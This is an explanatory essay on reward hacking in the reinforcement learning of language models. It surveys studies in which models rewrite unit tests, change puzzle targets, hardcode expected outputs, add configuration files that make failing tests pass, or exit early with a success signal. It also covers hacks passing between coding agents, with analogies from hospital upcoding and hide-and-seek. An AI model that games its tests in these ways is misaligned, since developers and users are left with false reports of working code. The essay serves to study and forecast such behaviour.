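Finding a loophole also takes skill. A model that can't write an exploit has practically no chance of producing it during training, even if it has read about it. The research group EleutherAI built a collection of coding problems with deliberately flawed graders, described in *Investigating reward hacking*. The easiest exploits only require the model to insert a certain string as a comment. In one of the harder problems, the grader calculates the right answers from the same inputs that it gives to the submitted code,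 so the code can swap those inputs for ones with known answers. EleutherAI found that Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, missed many types of exploit, and that models from Meta's Llama family were much worse at finding exploits when asked to look for them.

### A few cheats among 15,599 examples

Developers often fine-tune a model on examples before reinforcement learning, many of them from a stronger model. If some examples contain exploits, the policy starts with a higher p. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

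Their task is an arithmetic puzzle. The model has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It receives one file with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, and another with the test that checks the answer. The model returns both files, so it can cheat by changing the puzzle or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The training reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately checked each answer against the original puzzle and counted a rollout as a hack if it passed the test without solving that puzzle.

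Researchers ran reinforcement learning directly on eight openly available models, and only two learned to hack. The other six got better at the puzzles. Each training step appears to have used eight attempts at each of 32 puzzles, or 256 attempts, so each model made well over 100,000 in total. We can't tell from the six models' flat hack rates whether they never tried the exploit or tried it a few times without learning to use it regularly.

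Khalifa and colleagues then collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to filter such data. But o4-mini had sometimes cheated, without being asked to, when it couldn't find a solution. Its cheats also passed the test, so they stayed in the final set and made up about 1.2% of it, or fewer than 200 examples.

After fine-tuning on this set, the models still had hack rates near zero, but most started to exploit the test within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to hack when trained directly, peaked at hack rates of 80% to 90% during training. In a final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated on 96% of puzzles.

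Reinforcement learning can amplify cheating even when the rate after fine-tuning is near zero. A model that copied its fine-tuning examples exactly would cheat in 1.2% of rollouts, or about three of the 256 rollouts in the first step, which is enough for training to reward.

Two other results suggest that the cheating examples, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the hacking. When the researchers removed all the cheats from the set and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hack rate stayed near zero throughout. The model also became better at the real task than in any other condition they tried.

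The models also cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had been fine-tuned on o4-mini's examples, cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one of the two models that discovered hacking on their own, always changed the target instead. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it tried a few sums, the last of which gave 175, and then changed the target to 175. (The puzzle is solvable, since 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10 = 57.) The fine-tuning examples seem to have made one particular exploit more likely.

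Not every model followed the pattern. Llama 3.1-8B saw the same examples but hardly ever cheated, and the hack rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. To test whether smaller models had seen too few cheats, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on sets of 2,000 examples containing 5%, 10% or 20% cheats. More cheats led to earlier hacking in all three. Llama 3.2-3B eventually reached a hack rate of about 80% with every set, so the share of cheats affected only how fast it got there. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the 5% set and at roughly half with the others. A higher starting probability of cheating can thus make hacking begin earlier and sometimes also raise the final hack rate.

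The habit also carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems that the models had not trained on. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a judge model classified as cheating was 3% before any of the training and 38% after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. The judge agreed reasonably well with human raters. Instead of rewriting the test, the models used other tricks, such as returning the expected answers for the visible inputs, so they had learned something broader than one exploit.

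### Why Qwen was slow to hack in another experiment

EleutherAI had much more trouble getting models to hack. It started with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own flawed grader, and a secure grader checked whether the solution really worked. The problem descriptions contained hints about the flaws, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. The researchers trained mainly the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3 and tried many variations of the training method. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, part of the slow rise in measured hacking came from honest solutions with bugs, which some flawed graders accepted because they had too few tests.

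Qwen 3 models can learn to hack. Qwen3-8B hacked heavily in Countdown-Code after fine-tuning, and hacking became dominant in runs by Deng and colleagues that used two smaller Qwen 3 models. A likely reason for the difference is the number of loopholes. In Countdown-Code, one trick works on every puzzle, whereas in EleutherAI's collection each grader has its own flaw. Suppose 26 exploits each apply to an equal share of the problems, and the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the relevant exploit in each rollout. A run of 25,600 rollouts then has a 92% chance of hitting at least one exploit, but only a 9% chance of hitting any particular one. A first success helps on few other problems, unless the model learns a general habit of looking for flaws.

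EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't pick up this general habit easily. To check, it fine-tuned several models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of the exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen's rate fell below 5%. Testing whether a model can hack when asked is therefore a poor way to predict how soon it will hack during training.

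### Estimating a probability too small to measure

Someone who knew p before a run could use the formula to see whether a hack was likely. But if an exploit occurs once in a million rollouts, measuring p directly with any confidence takes several million. In a later study, EleutherAI tried to avoid needing so many rollouts by using importance sampling, a statistical method that deliberately makes a rare event common and then corrects the estimate to account for the change.

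A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before its answer. The researchers gave the model the first few words of a chain of thought that tends to lead to an exploit, let it continue, and counted the exploits. They then gave each exploit a weight:

weight = probability that the model itself would write this opening / probability of the opening in the source that supplied it

Suppose the source uses a certain opening in one of every ten samples, while the model would write it once in 100,000. The source then produces the opening 10,000 times as often as the model would, so each exploit that follows it counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit. If half of the solutions that begin this way are exploits, they add 0.1 × 0.5 × 1/10,000, or five in a million, to the estimate.

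The method works well only if the model might plausibly write the openings itself. EleutherAI took its openings from a second copy of the same model, GPT-OSS 20B, which it had fine-tuned on exploits without any reasoning. When this copy wrote a chain of thought before an exploit, the reasoning still resembled the original model's style. These openings were much more natural to the model than ones from Claude or from a copy of a different model, and they led to more exploits.

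To check the estimates, the researchers fine-tuned the model on one set of exploit types and saved it at several points, called checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they compared the estimated rate of other exploit types with the rate measured by direct sampling.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
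| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The first two estimates are about 100,000 times too low. A team planning a run of a million rollouts would have concluded from the first that it had a 0.3% chance of seeing even one exploit, when it should have expected about 290. The estimates came close only once exploits were common enough to count directly. (The impossible figure of 110% reflects how noisy the weights are.)

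EleutherAI found that at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in the reasoning. In these cases, the model seemed to be trying to solve the problem and happened to write code that exploited the flaw. By checkpoint 44, the share of exploits without such words had fallen to about 17%. The openings all led toward deliberate exploits, so they missed the accidental ones, which were the most common kind early on. A model's first exploit may therefore look like an ordinary bug.

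The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Ranking cases by the trend over the first few checkpoints put all six in which a type of exploit later passed a 10% rate above all ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten cases came from models that EleutherAI had never trained on exploits, so the test mostly showed that the trend could distinguish between kinds of training. EleutherAI also used fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning because its results are more predictable. The researchers acknowledge that identifying which exploits will emerge within a single reinforcement learning run is much harder.

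### The seekers that surfed on boxes

Importance sampling also requires some idea of the exploit in advance. Several years earlier, an experiment at OpenAI produced an exploit that the researchers hadn't expected. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated players at hide-and-seek in a world with movable boxes, ramps and walls. At each moment, hiders earned a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite reward. The reward included nothing for using boxes or ramps. Unlike a language model, these players had no pretraining.

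After about 25 million episodes, or games, the hiders learned to build forts from boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to climb in with ramps, and the hiders took 10 million more to learn to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. That makes 110 million episodes, though Baker and colleagues also report that their standard model took 132.3 million to reach the ramp defense. They thought no new strategies would follow, but at about 380 million episodes in total, the seekers began to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surf" it across the floor to the hiders' fort. This worked because the simulation let a player propel itself even when it wasn't standing on the ground, and the box it was holding moved with it.

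The researchers report when box surfing appeared, but not when other exploits did, such as hiders leaving the play area behind a shield of boxes. Surfing may have appeared late partly because it gave the seekers little advantage earlier, when they had an easier way in using the ramps that the hiders later locked away. Its probability may also have been low for a long time. Whether surfing counts as gaming is debatable, since the seekers really did find the hiders. According to OpenAI's account of the project, agents quite often exploit a simulated environment or its physics in ways that its builders didn't intend.

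### Reading the rule first

Training can reinforce an exploit only after the policy has produced it in a rollout, which the hide-and-seek players had to do by chance. People can work out a loophole before trying it. At the British hospitals that postponed patients' first consultations, anyone who read the definition of the waiting time could see when the clock started and work out what would happen if it started later, before delaying a single patient. Staff could also hear about the trick from another hospital.

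A model that writes a chain of thought can read the test file, notice a flaw and use it in the same rollout, which takes far less luck than finding the right actions by chance. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found visible hacking only in models that, when probed, also showed some understanding of their grader.

Some models can also learn from failed attempts without further training. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played a series of text games containing a deliberate loophole, and could see a record of their earlier games. They often needed several games to find the loophole, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. Two other models never found it in this setup. For a policy in training, reasoning shortens the search for an exploit, but finding one still depends on chance because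 the policy has to sample the line of thought that leads to it.

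## How a rare exploit becomes common

When training rewards an exploit, the model uses it more often, so later steps contain more examples to reward. The hack rate tends to follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat while the exploit is rare, steep in the middle, and flat again once almost every rollout contains it. The length of the first flat stretch depends on how strongly training reinforces the exploit while it is still rare.

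### Two growth laws

The push is easiest to describe in log-odds. The log-odds of an exploit with probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). They are 0 at a probability of 50%, −4.6 at 1% and −6.9 at 0.1%. When the log-odds rise by a small amount, p rises by p(1 − p) times that amount.

The simplest assumption is that the log-odds rise by the same amount, c, in every step. The hack rate then grows by c × p(1 − p) per step, and adding up the time from p to one half gives a constant-speed law:

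steps to 50% = (1/c) × ln((1 − p)/p)

A trait spreads through a population in the same way when its carriers have a fixed advantage. Biologists describe this with the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its current size and to how far the type's success exceeds the average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) uses the equation to compare GRPO to natural selection.

GRPO's push varies with how common the exploit is, though. Suppose the exploit is the only way to earn reward on a task and 1% of a large group of rollouts use it. Each hack then has an advantage of about 10, but hacks are so rare that the average push on the log-odds is about 0.1. When half of the rollouts hack, each hack has an advantage of only 1, but the average push is 0.5. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that, with pass/fail rewards, the strength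 of the push always equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which is also the number the advantage formula divides by.

In a large group, this standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The hack rate therefore grows by c × (p(1 − p))^1.5 per step, which gives a square-root law:

steps to 50% = (1/c) × 2(1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p))

The constant-speed law still describes some kinds of training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient ascent doesn't quite produce the replicator equation, but that natural gradient ascent does. (Natural gradient ascent measures a step by how much the policy's behavior changes, rather than by how much its parameters change.)

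The two laws give very different pictures of a run. For an exploit that starts at 0.1%, the time to reach 50% divides up like this:

| Rise in the hack rate | Share of the time, constant-speed law | Share of the time, square-root law |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 33% | 69% |
| 1% to 10% | 35% | 23% |
| 10% to 50% | 32% | 8% |

Under the square-root law, a chart of the run would show almost nothing for two thirds of the time and then a sudden rise, although nothing new happened at that moment. Rarity also matters more under this law. If the log-odds rise at constant speed, an exploit that starts at 0.01% takes about twice as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 1%. Under the square-root law, it takes about ten times as long. Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The push is then p(1 − p), and the rarer exploit takes more than 90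 times as long.

Real groups are also small, so most contain no example of a rare exploit. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task on which 5% of attempts succeed gets only 54% of the ideal push with groups of eight, and needs groups of 69 to get 95% of it. Very rare exploits therefore spread more slowly than the square-root law predicts.

### Five planted words

Experiments in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) allow a rough test of the two laws. Prime Intellect, which hosts reinforcement learning runs for other developers, had a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, write stories about an ancient forest. In each run, stories earned a higher reward if they contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. The researchers measured how often the model used the word before training and how many training steps passed before the word appeared in half of the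 stories.

For each law, the table below uses the value of c that best fits the four runs that reached 50%.

| Planted word | Rate before training | Actual steps to 50% | Constant-speed law | Square-root law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 17 | 8 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 29 | 21 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 38 | 39 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 40 | 48 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 45 | 67 |

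The square-root law fits better, but both laws predict that "Tuesday" would rise sooner than it did. It had reached 47.7% when the run ended at step 100. Its starting rate is very uncertain. The five rates match 50, 10, 3, 2 and 1 stories out of 640, so "Tuesday" may have appeared only once in the sample. The square-root law would match the run if the true rate were 0.07%, and one hit in 640 stories would not be surprising at that rate. The constant-speed law would need a true rate of about one in 1.6 million, which would make the word very unlikely to appear in the sample at all.

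Prime Intellect reports that above a starting rate of about 1%, each doubling of the rate saves three to five steps, and that the relationship flattens below that. But in its data, the relationship seems to get steeper. Between "midnight" and "copper", each halving of the starting rate adds about 12 steps, and the last halving, from "copper" to "Tuesday", adds more than 55.

Five runs can only illustrate the laws. The optimizer and reward normalization were not chosen to match the assumptions behind either formula, and many optimizers rescale updates in a way that can amplify a weak learning signal. The words also differ in more than their frequency. "Copper" fits easily into a forest story, as in "copper key", and rewarding it changed little else, whereas rewarding "Tuesday" changed what the stories were about. The share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points and the share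 containing "seven" by 12, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. The model may have been slow to use "Tuesday" partly because it had to write a different kind of story.

Prime Intellect concludes that rarity can delay an exploit but not prevent it. That is true in principle, but 0.16% is not very rare. With the value of c from the table, the square-root law predicts that a word with a one in a million chance would reach 50% in about 2,700 steps. But at the 128 rollouts per step used here, the model would write such a word only once in about 7,800 steps, so the run would probably end before training had an example to amplify.

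In a related experiment with the word "silver", the word's frequency stayed near zero, then climbed to about 50% over roughly 20 steps, and soon the word appeared almost everywhere. The variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of the word passing 50%. Prime Intellect treats this peak as the mechanism behind the takeoff, but a yes-or-no outcome always varies most when it happens half the time, so the peak comes too late to serve as a warning.

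### Competition from the honest task

The "silver" experiments also tested how an exploit competes with honest work. The model wrote short texts under rules such as using only lowercase letters and writing exactly five sentences. Its reward was a weighted average of a visible score for following the rules and a hidden bonus for the word "silver". Prime Intellect kept the prompts and the bonus the same and changed only how it calculated the visible score.

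| Visible score | How the model did on it | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must follow every rule | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule is enough | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all the rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The exploit spread fastest when the model either could not do the honest task or had already mastered it, and slowest when the model could still improve at it. Prime Intellect's explanation is that the exploit and the honest task compete for a limited learning signal, since each rollout provides little information beyond whether it beat the group's average.

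The advantage formula gives a more concrete reason. Suppose the word adds 0.1 to the reward and appears in 1% of texts. If all the texts get the same visible score, the word accounts for all the variation in reward, and texts with the word have an advantage about 10 higher than the rest. If the visible scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the formula divides by a standard deviation about ten times larger, and the gap shrinks to about 1. A tiny bonus can therefore dominate training when the texts' rewards are otherwise the same.

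Some of the differences in the table, such as the one between 47 and 58 steps, may be due to chance, because repeated runs of the same training can vary a lot. The difference between 38 and 77 steps is more convincing.

The result for mastered tasks also depends on the kind of exploit. Using the word "silver" adds a bonus to the honest score, so it raises the reward even when the honest work is perfect. A program that passes its unit tests without solving the problem gets no bonus, so this exploit gains nothing on problems the model already solves every time.

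Exploits of the bonus kind are common when a judge model scores answers against a list of criteria. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced six of them, each based on a bias in the judge. Exploits involving tone or particular words tended to start spreading early in training, while self-praise started later. The researchers linked the timing to how closely each bias was entangled with the task, much as "copper" and "Tuesday" differed in how well they suited a forest.

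Two attempts to discourage "silver" backfired. Prime Intellect added a rule against using the letter "v", which any text containing "silver" breaks. But many other words contain a "v", so the rule made a high visible score harder to reach, which helped the exploit. In another test, the prompt included an instruction not to write about metals or metallic colors. The exploit then began rising sharply at step 41 instead of step 64, and in a larger model at step 53 instead of 66. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made related words more likely, including the forbidden ones, which would have raised the exploit's starting probability.

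### A simulator for hack rates

The growth laws describe one exploit on one task. A real run has hundreds of tasks, and the exploit may be common on some and absent on others. Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict the outcome of such a run before anyone pays for it.

For each training problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that a rollout solves the problem honestly, hacks, or does neither, without modeling the neural network. Deng and colleagues estimated the starting values by sampling the model before reinforcement learning, 1,024 times per problem for their main loophole.

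At each step, the simulator takes the problems that the planned run would use next and draws outcomes for each one at random. If a problem's probabilities are 10% honest, 2% hack and 88% neither, 16 draws might give two honest solutions, one hack and 13 failures. The simulator then scores the outcomes against each other, as GRPO does, and gives the hack and the honest solutions the same high score.

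The simulator uses these scores to update the log-odds of honest solutions and hacks. For each, it records how far training has shifted the log-odds from their starting value. Leaving out the learning rate and some smoothing, the update is:

new shift = (1 + multiplicative effect) × old shift + additive effect

The multiplicative effect strengthens or weakens a shift that is already under way. Only the additive effect can start one, because every shift begins at zero and multiplying zero gives zero.

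Both effects depend on the whole batch. Each combination of problem and behavior has a few learned numbers that describe how strongly it influences other problems and is influenced by them. A rewarded hack on one problem can therefore make hacking more likely on many others, including some outside the batch.

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 training runs, with more than 19 million rollouts, on programming problems with one of two loopholes. They set the threshold for onset at 50%. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training recipes, which differed in learning rate, number of rollouts and order of problems.

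The simulator's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. When the researchers instead estimated each recipe's median from five real runs and compared it with five others, the error was 23.5%. The simulator was more accurate because it generated 100 runs per recipe, which averages out more of the random variation. It also ranked the recipes better, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order, compared with 0.67 for the real runs.

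The averages make both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because both had zero error under the recipe with the lowest learning rate. This is probably because hacking never passed 50% under that recipe and the researchers counted the last step as the onset. Without this recipe, the average errors are about 13% and 27%. The simulator also needs earlier runs where the model exploited the same kind of loophole on the same problems, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

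Hacking began earlier when training used more rollouts per problem. A larger group is more likely to include a first instance of the exploit, and Bay and Yearick's formula suggests that larger groups also reinforce a rare exploit more strongly on average. If an exploit appears in 1% of rollouts and nothing else passes, groups of 16 give it on average 37% of the reinforcement it would get in an infinitely large group, and groups of 64 give it 67%.

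The order of the problems also affected when hacking began. Putting easy problems first, a common choice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems together at the end, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with a hack the model has already discovered. They also used the simulator to choose four orders designed to delay hacking. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four ordinary ones. The share of honest, correct solutions before hacking began was also 4.7% higher in relative terms, so the delay didn't impair learning.

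### When a higher starting rate doesn't bring earlier hacking

Deng and colleagues also found that a model that hacks more often before training can take much longer to reach the onset. Prime Intellect found that a higher starting rate leads to faster hacking, but it compared runs with the same model, prompt and reward, changing only the word. Those runs also used a single story prompt, so the exploit didn't have to spread from one task to another.

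A model's average hack rate at the start of training leaves out differences that affect how hacking spreads. Suppose one model hacks in 40% of attempts on five problems out of 100 and never on the rest, while another hacks in 1% of attempts on every problem. The first model's average hack rate is 2%, compared with 1% for the second. But training can quickly reinforce the second model's hacks on every problem, while the first model's hacks have to carry over to the 95 problems where it never tries them. The first model may also be better at solving problems honestly, which would give its hacks less of an advantage.

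A starting rate can also include the wrong behavior. One loophole rewarded any program that passed the examples shown in the prompt. Before training, most programs that passed only these examples were honest but incorrect attempts. Clear cases of hardcoding, in which the program just returns the expected answers, were much rarer, but hardcoding eventually dominated. According to the simulator, hacks on a problem about coloring a grid had the strongest influence on other problems. In one rollout, the model's program returned the right answers for the three example grids and zero for every other grid.

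A developer can therefore use the starting rate to compare exploits when everything else stays the same. To compare models or training recipes, the developer also needs to know where the hacks occur, how easily they carry over to other problems and how often honest attempts succeed.

### From one agent to another

All the rollouts in a training step come from one policy, so a single update can make an exploit more likely in every later attempt. Separate agents don't share updates, but an exploit can still pass between them if one agent copies another's work.

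Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, using models that had learned to hack during reinforcement learning. One, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, hacked mainly by adding a configuration file that made failing tests show up as passes. The researchers gave other models several of its programs as examples from a teammate, then asked them to solve new problems, without changing those models' parameters. They counted a new program as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the flawed test and failed a stricter one.

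| Model that saw the examples | Hack rate after 3 examples | Hack rate after 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the other openly available models almost never copied the hack. Hu and colleagues point out that a model with a low rate may be unwilling to cheat or unable to work out how. The form of the hack also mattered. A second source model ended the test program early with a signal that reported success, and other models copied that hack much less often. The configuration file looked like ordinary test setup that a programmer might reuse, while the early exit didn't appear related to the problem.

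GPT-5.5 resisted hacking partly because it had only one attempt. When it could see the error messages from a failed first program and try again, it hacked in about 15% of cases after three examples and 25% after ten. Hacking also spread through plans. Every model tested produced some hacks when carrying out plain-language instructions written by the Qwen model, while instructions from a clean planner led to almost none.

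The researchers then removed the source and let each agent learn from the passing programs of the one before it. If only a small share of these programs are hacks, each new agent multiplies that share by a propagation factor:

R = kθ/u

Here k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it hacks after seeing exactly one hacked example, and u is the chance that it passes without seeing any. The share grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose an agent sees five examples and has a 10% chance of hacking after seeing one hacked example. If it solves 80% of problems without seeing a hack, R is about 0.6 and the hack dies out. If it solves only 30%, R is about 1.7 and the hack spreads, because there are fewer honest programs to dilute it.

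Copying between agents multiplies a small share by a fixed factor each time, as the constant-speed law does at the start, so it fits that law better than the square-root law. The experiments broadly agreed with the formula. Across all the problems, honest solutions diluted the hacks. On hard problems, however, hacks persisted in several chains, and in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents the early exit became more common. Code comments justifying the early exit also became more frequent and more persuasive from agent to agent. Review by the coder or a separate model reduced the number of hacks delivered, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions.

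### Medicare's better-paid diagnoses

Exploits can also spread more slowly between separate organizations, as one did among American hospitals. Since the 1980s, Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older people, has paid hospitals a fixed fee per admission based on the patient's diagnosis. Hospitals choose the diagnosis code, so they can earn more by upcoding, or moving patients into better-paid categories. Upcoding ranges from carefully recording real complications to fraud, and only some of it is gaming.

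Silverman and Skinner (2001), in *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?*, studied patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections. The two categories are often hard to tell apart, but hospitals were paid about $2,000 more for the second. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points in hospitals that remained not-for-profit, 23 points in those that remained for-profit, and 37 points in those that converted to for-profit. The study also found some evidence that not-for-profit hospitals in markets dominated by for-profit ones upcoded almost as much as their competitors. They may have been imitating those competitors or responding to financial pressure from them.

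In *Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control*, Dafny and Dranove (2006) studied a Medicare billing loophole that widened in 1988. Many diagnoses had two codes, and until then the better-paid code covered any patient who had complications or was over 69. Medicare then dropped the age rule and recalculated the fees, so recording a complication became worth about $550 per admission. Dafny and Dranove calculated how much extra Medicare revenue each hospital could get by moving all its patients with the lower-paid code to the higher-paid code for the same diagnosis.

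| Median unused room to upcode, as a share of Medicare revenue | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospitals | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.7% |
| Members of for-profit hospital systems | 1.3% | 6.0% | 4.8% |

Although the rule was public, the typical hospital used only about a tenth of the new room between 1988 and 1989, while hospitals in for-profit systems used about a fifth. No hospital could have used all of it honestly, since many patients had no complications. Upcoding took trained staff, sophisticated software and sometimes expensive consultants, which a system could share among its hospitals. Some managers also had stronger reasons to upcode. One for-profit chain, for example, based bonuses partly on how many complications its hospitals recorded.

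Upcoding also spread when hospitals changed their management. Between 1989 and 1992, about 3.3% of the independent hospitals in the study joined for-profit systems, mostly by hiring an outside company to run them. The fifth of hospitals with the most unused room to upcode were 2.4 to 2.9 percentage points more likely to join than the fifth with the least. The hospitals that joined then increased their upcoding more than similar hospitals that stayed independent. Unused room didn't predict who joined for-profit systems before the rule changed, or after 1992, when the government was cracking down on fraud. It never predicted who joined not-for-profit systems. This makes it less likely that these hospitals were attractive targets for some unrelated reason.

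Hu and colleagues found similar selection among AI agents. They asked models to assign tasks to one of four coding agents, based partly on the agents' records of passing the flawed tests. Several models chose the hacking agent more often than they chose a clean version of it in the same position, though they did not start to hack themselves. An exploit can therefore spread even if nobody else learns it, because the agents or managers who use it get more of the work.

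## How hack rates change over long runs

Under the growth laws, a hack rate climbs once and then stays near its ceiling. Some recorded runs follow this pattern, but in others the exploit levels off at well under 100% of rollouts, fades and comes back, or never spreads even though the loophole stays open throughout.

### A model that was at its best at step 100

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, by Mohammad Beigi, Ming Jin and Lifu Huang, has one of the most detailed records of how hack rates change during training. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, a 14-billion-parameter coding model, on about 3,200 programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete suite. A program could pass these tests without solving the problem by returning an object that counts as equal to anything, ending the tests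 early with a success signal, or adding a configuration file that changes the results. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on these proxy tests but less than 10% on the complete suite, which was the gold evaluation.

The proxy pass rate climbed to 0.86, so anyone watching only the reward would have seen steady progress. The gold pass rate, which measures performance on the real tests, also rose at first and peaked at 0.49 near step 100, but by the end it had fallen to 0.12, about a quarter of its peak. Sustained hacking, which the researchers defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164. The hack rate was about 40% at step 180 and leveled off near 65%.

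The gold score began to fall about 60 steps before sustained hacking set in. In between, more and more programs passed the proxy tests but only some of the gold tests. Beigi and colleagues call these programs "narrow-honest" and don't count them as hacks. Metric decay was therefore well under way while the hack rate still looked harmless. A developer who waited for hacking to become common before ending training would have stopped dozens of steps after the best model.

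The model had also tried at least one exploit long before hacking became common in this run. In one published example, it submitted the always-equal object at step 40, and its reasoning treated this as a legitimate way to match the expected output. At step 80, the reasoning included doubts about whether this counted. By step 140, it stated that the program didn't sort anything but would pass the tests.

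### Three abilities that came before the hacking

Beigi and colleagues also tested how the model's understanding of its grader changed during training. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same programs, some honest and some not, and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether there was a specific way for it to pass without solving the task. Two other models scored the replies from 0 to 5, and their scores agreed well with human annotators' scores.

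The researchers then looked for the same abilities in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads a prompt. They found the abilities in the same order with both methods.

| Development | Step, from the model's answers | Step, from its activations |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | 27 | 22 |
| Predicting what the grader will accept | 47 | 43 |
| Explaining how to exploit the difference | 103 | 96 |
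| Sustained hacking | 164 | |

The order makes sense, since a model can hardly explain how a wrong program gets past a grader if it can't tell the program is wrong. But the questions were leading, because they mentioned a limited evaluator and asked for a mechanism. They therefore measured what the model could work out when prompted, which may differ from what it considered during training. About a third of the exploit reasoning that the questions drew out was missing from the model's chain of thought.

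To forecast hacking, the researchers combined the three abilities into one score, the share of known hacks for which the model answered all three questions well. When the score was about 0.15, sustained hacking was more than 60 steps away. At 0.35 it was about 40 steps away, and at 0.55 about 20. They also grouped 200 checkpoints from before the onset according to current hack rate and score. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later for each group.

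| Hack rate at the checkpoint | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

A checkpoint that hardly hacked but had a high score was thus closer to heavy hacking than one that already hacked in 15% to 30% of attempts but had a low score. The score would be a useful warning, because the hack rate alone gives none. However, the table doesn't control for training step. High-scoring checkpoints probably came later in their runs, and in repeated runs of one recipe, the step number alone might predict hacking fairly well. The score also requires known hacks to ask about, so a developer would need some idea of the exploit in advance.

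Some evidence suggests that the abilities contribute to hacking and don't merely precede it. When Beigi and colleagues removed the corresponding patterns from the model's activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a grader hardly changed. But the model also wrote fewer narrow-honest programs and had more ordinary failures. They conclude that the patterns affect how the model responds to a grader in general, and they don't recommend removing them as a cure.

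### Hard problems and easy problems

A single training run can be unusual, so Deng and colleagues predict a range of steps for the onset of hacking under each recipe, rather than one step. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated each experiment ten times with the training data in a different order each time.

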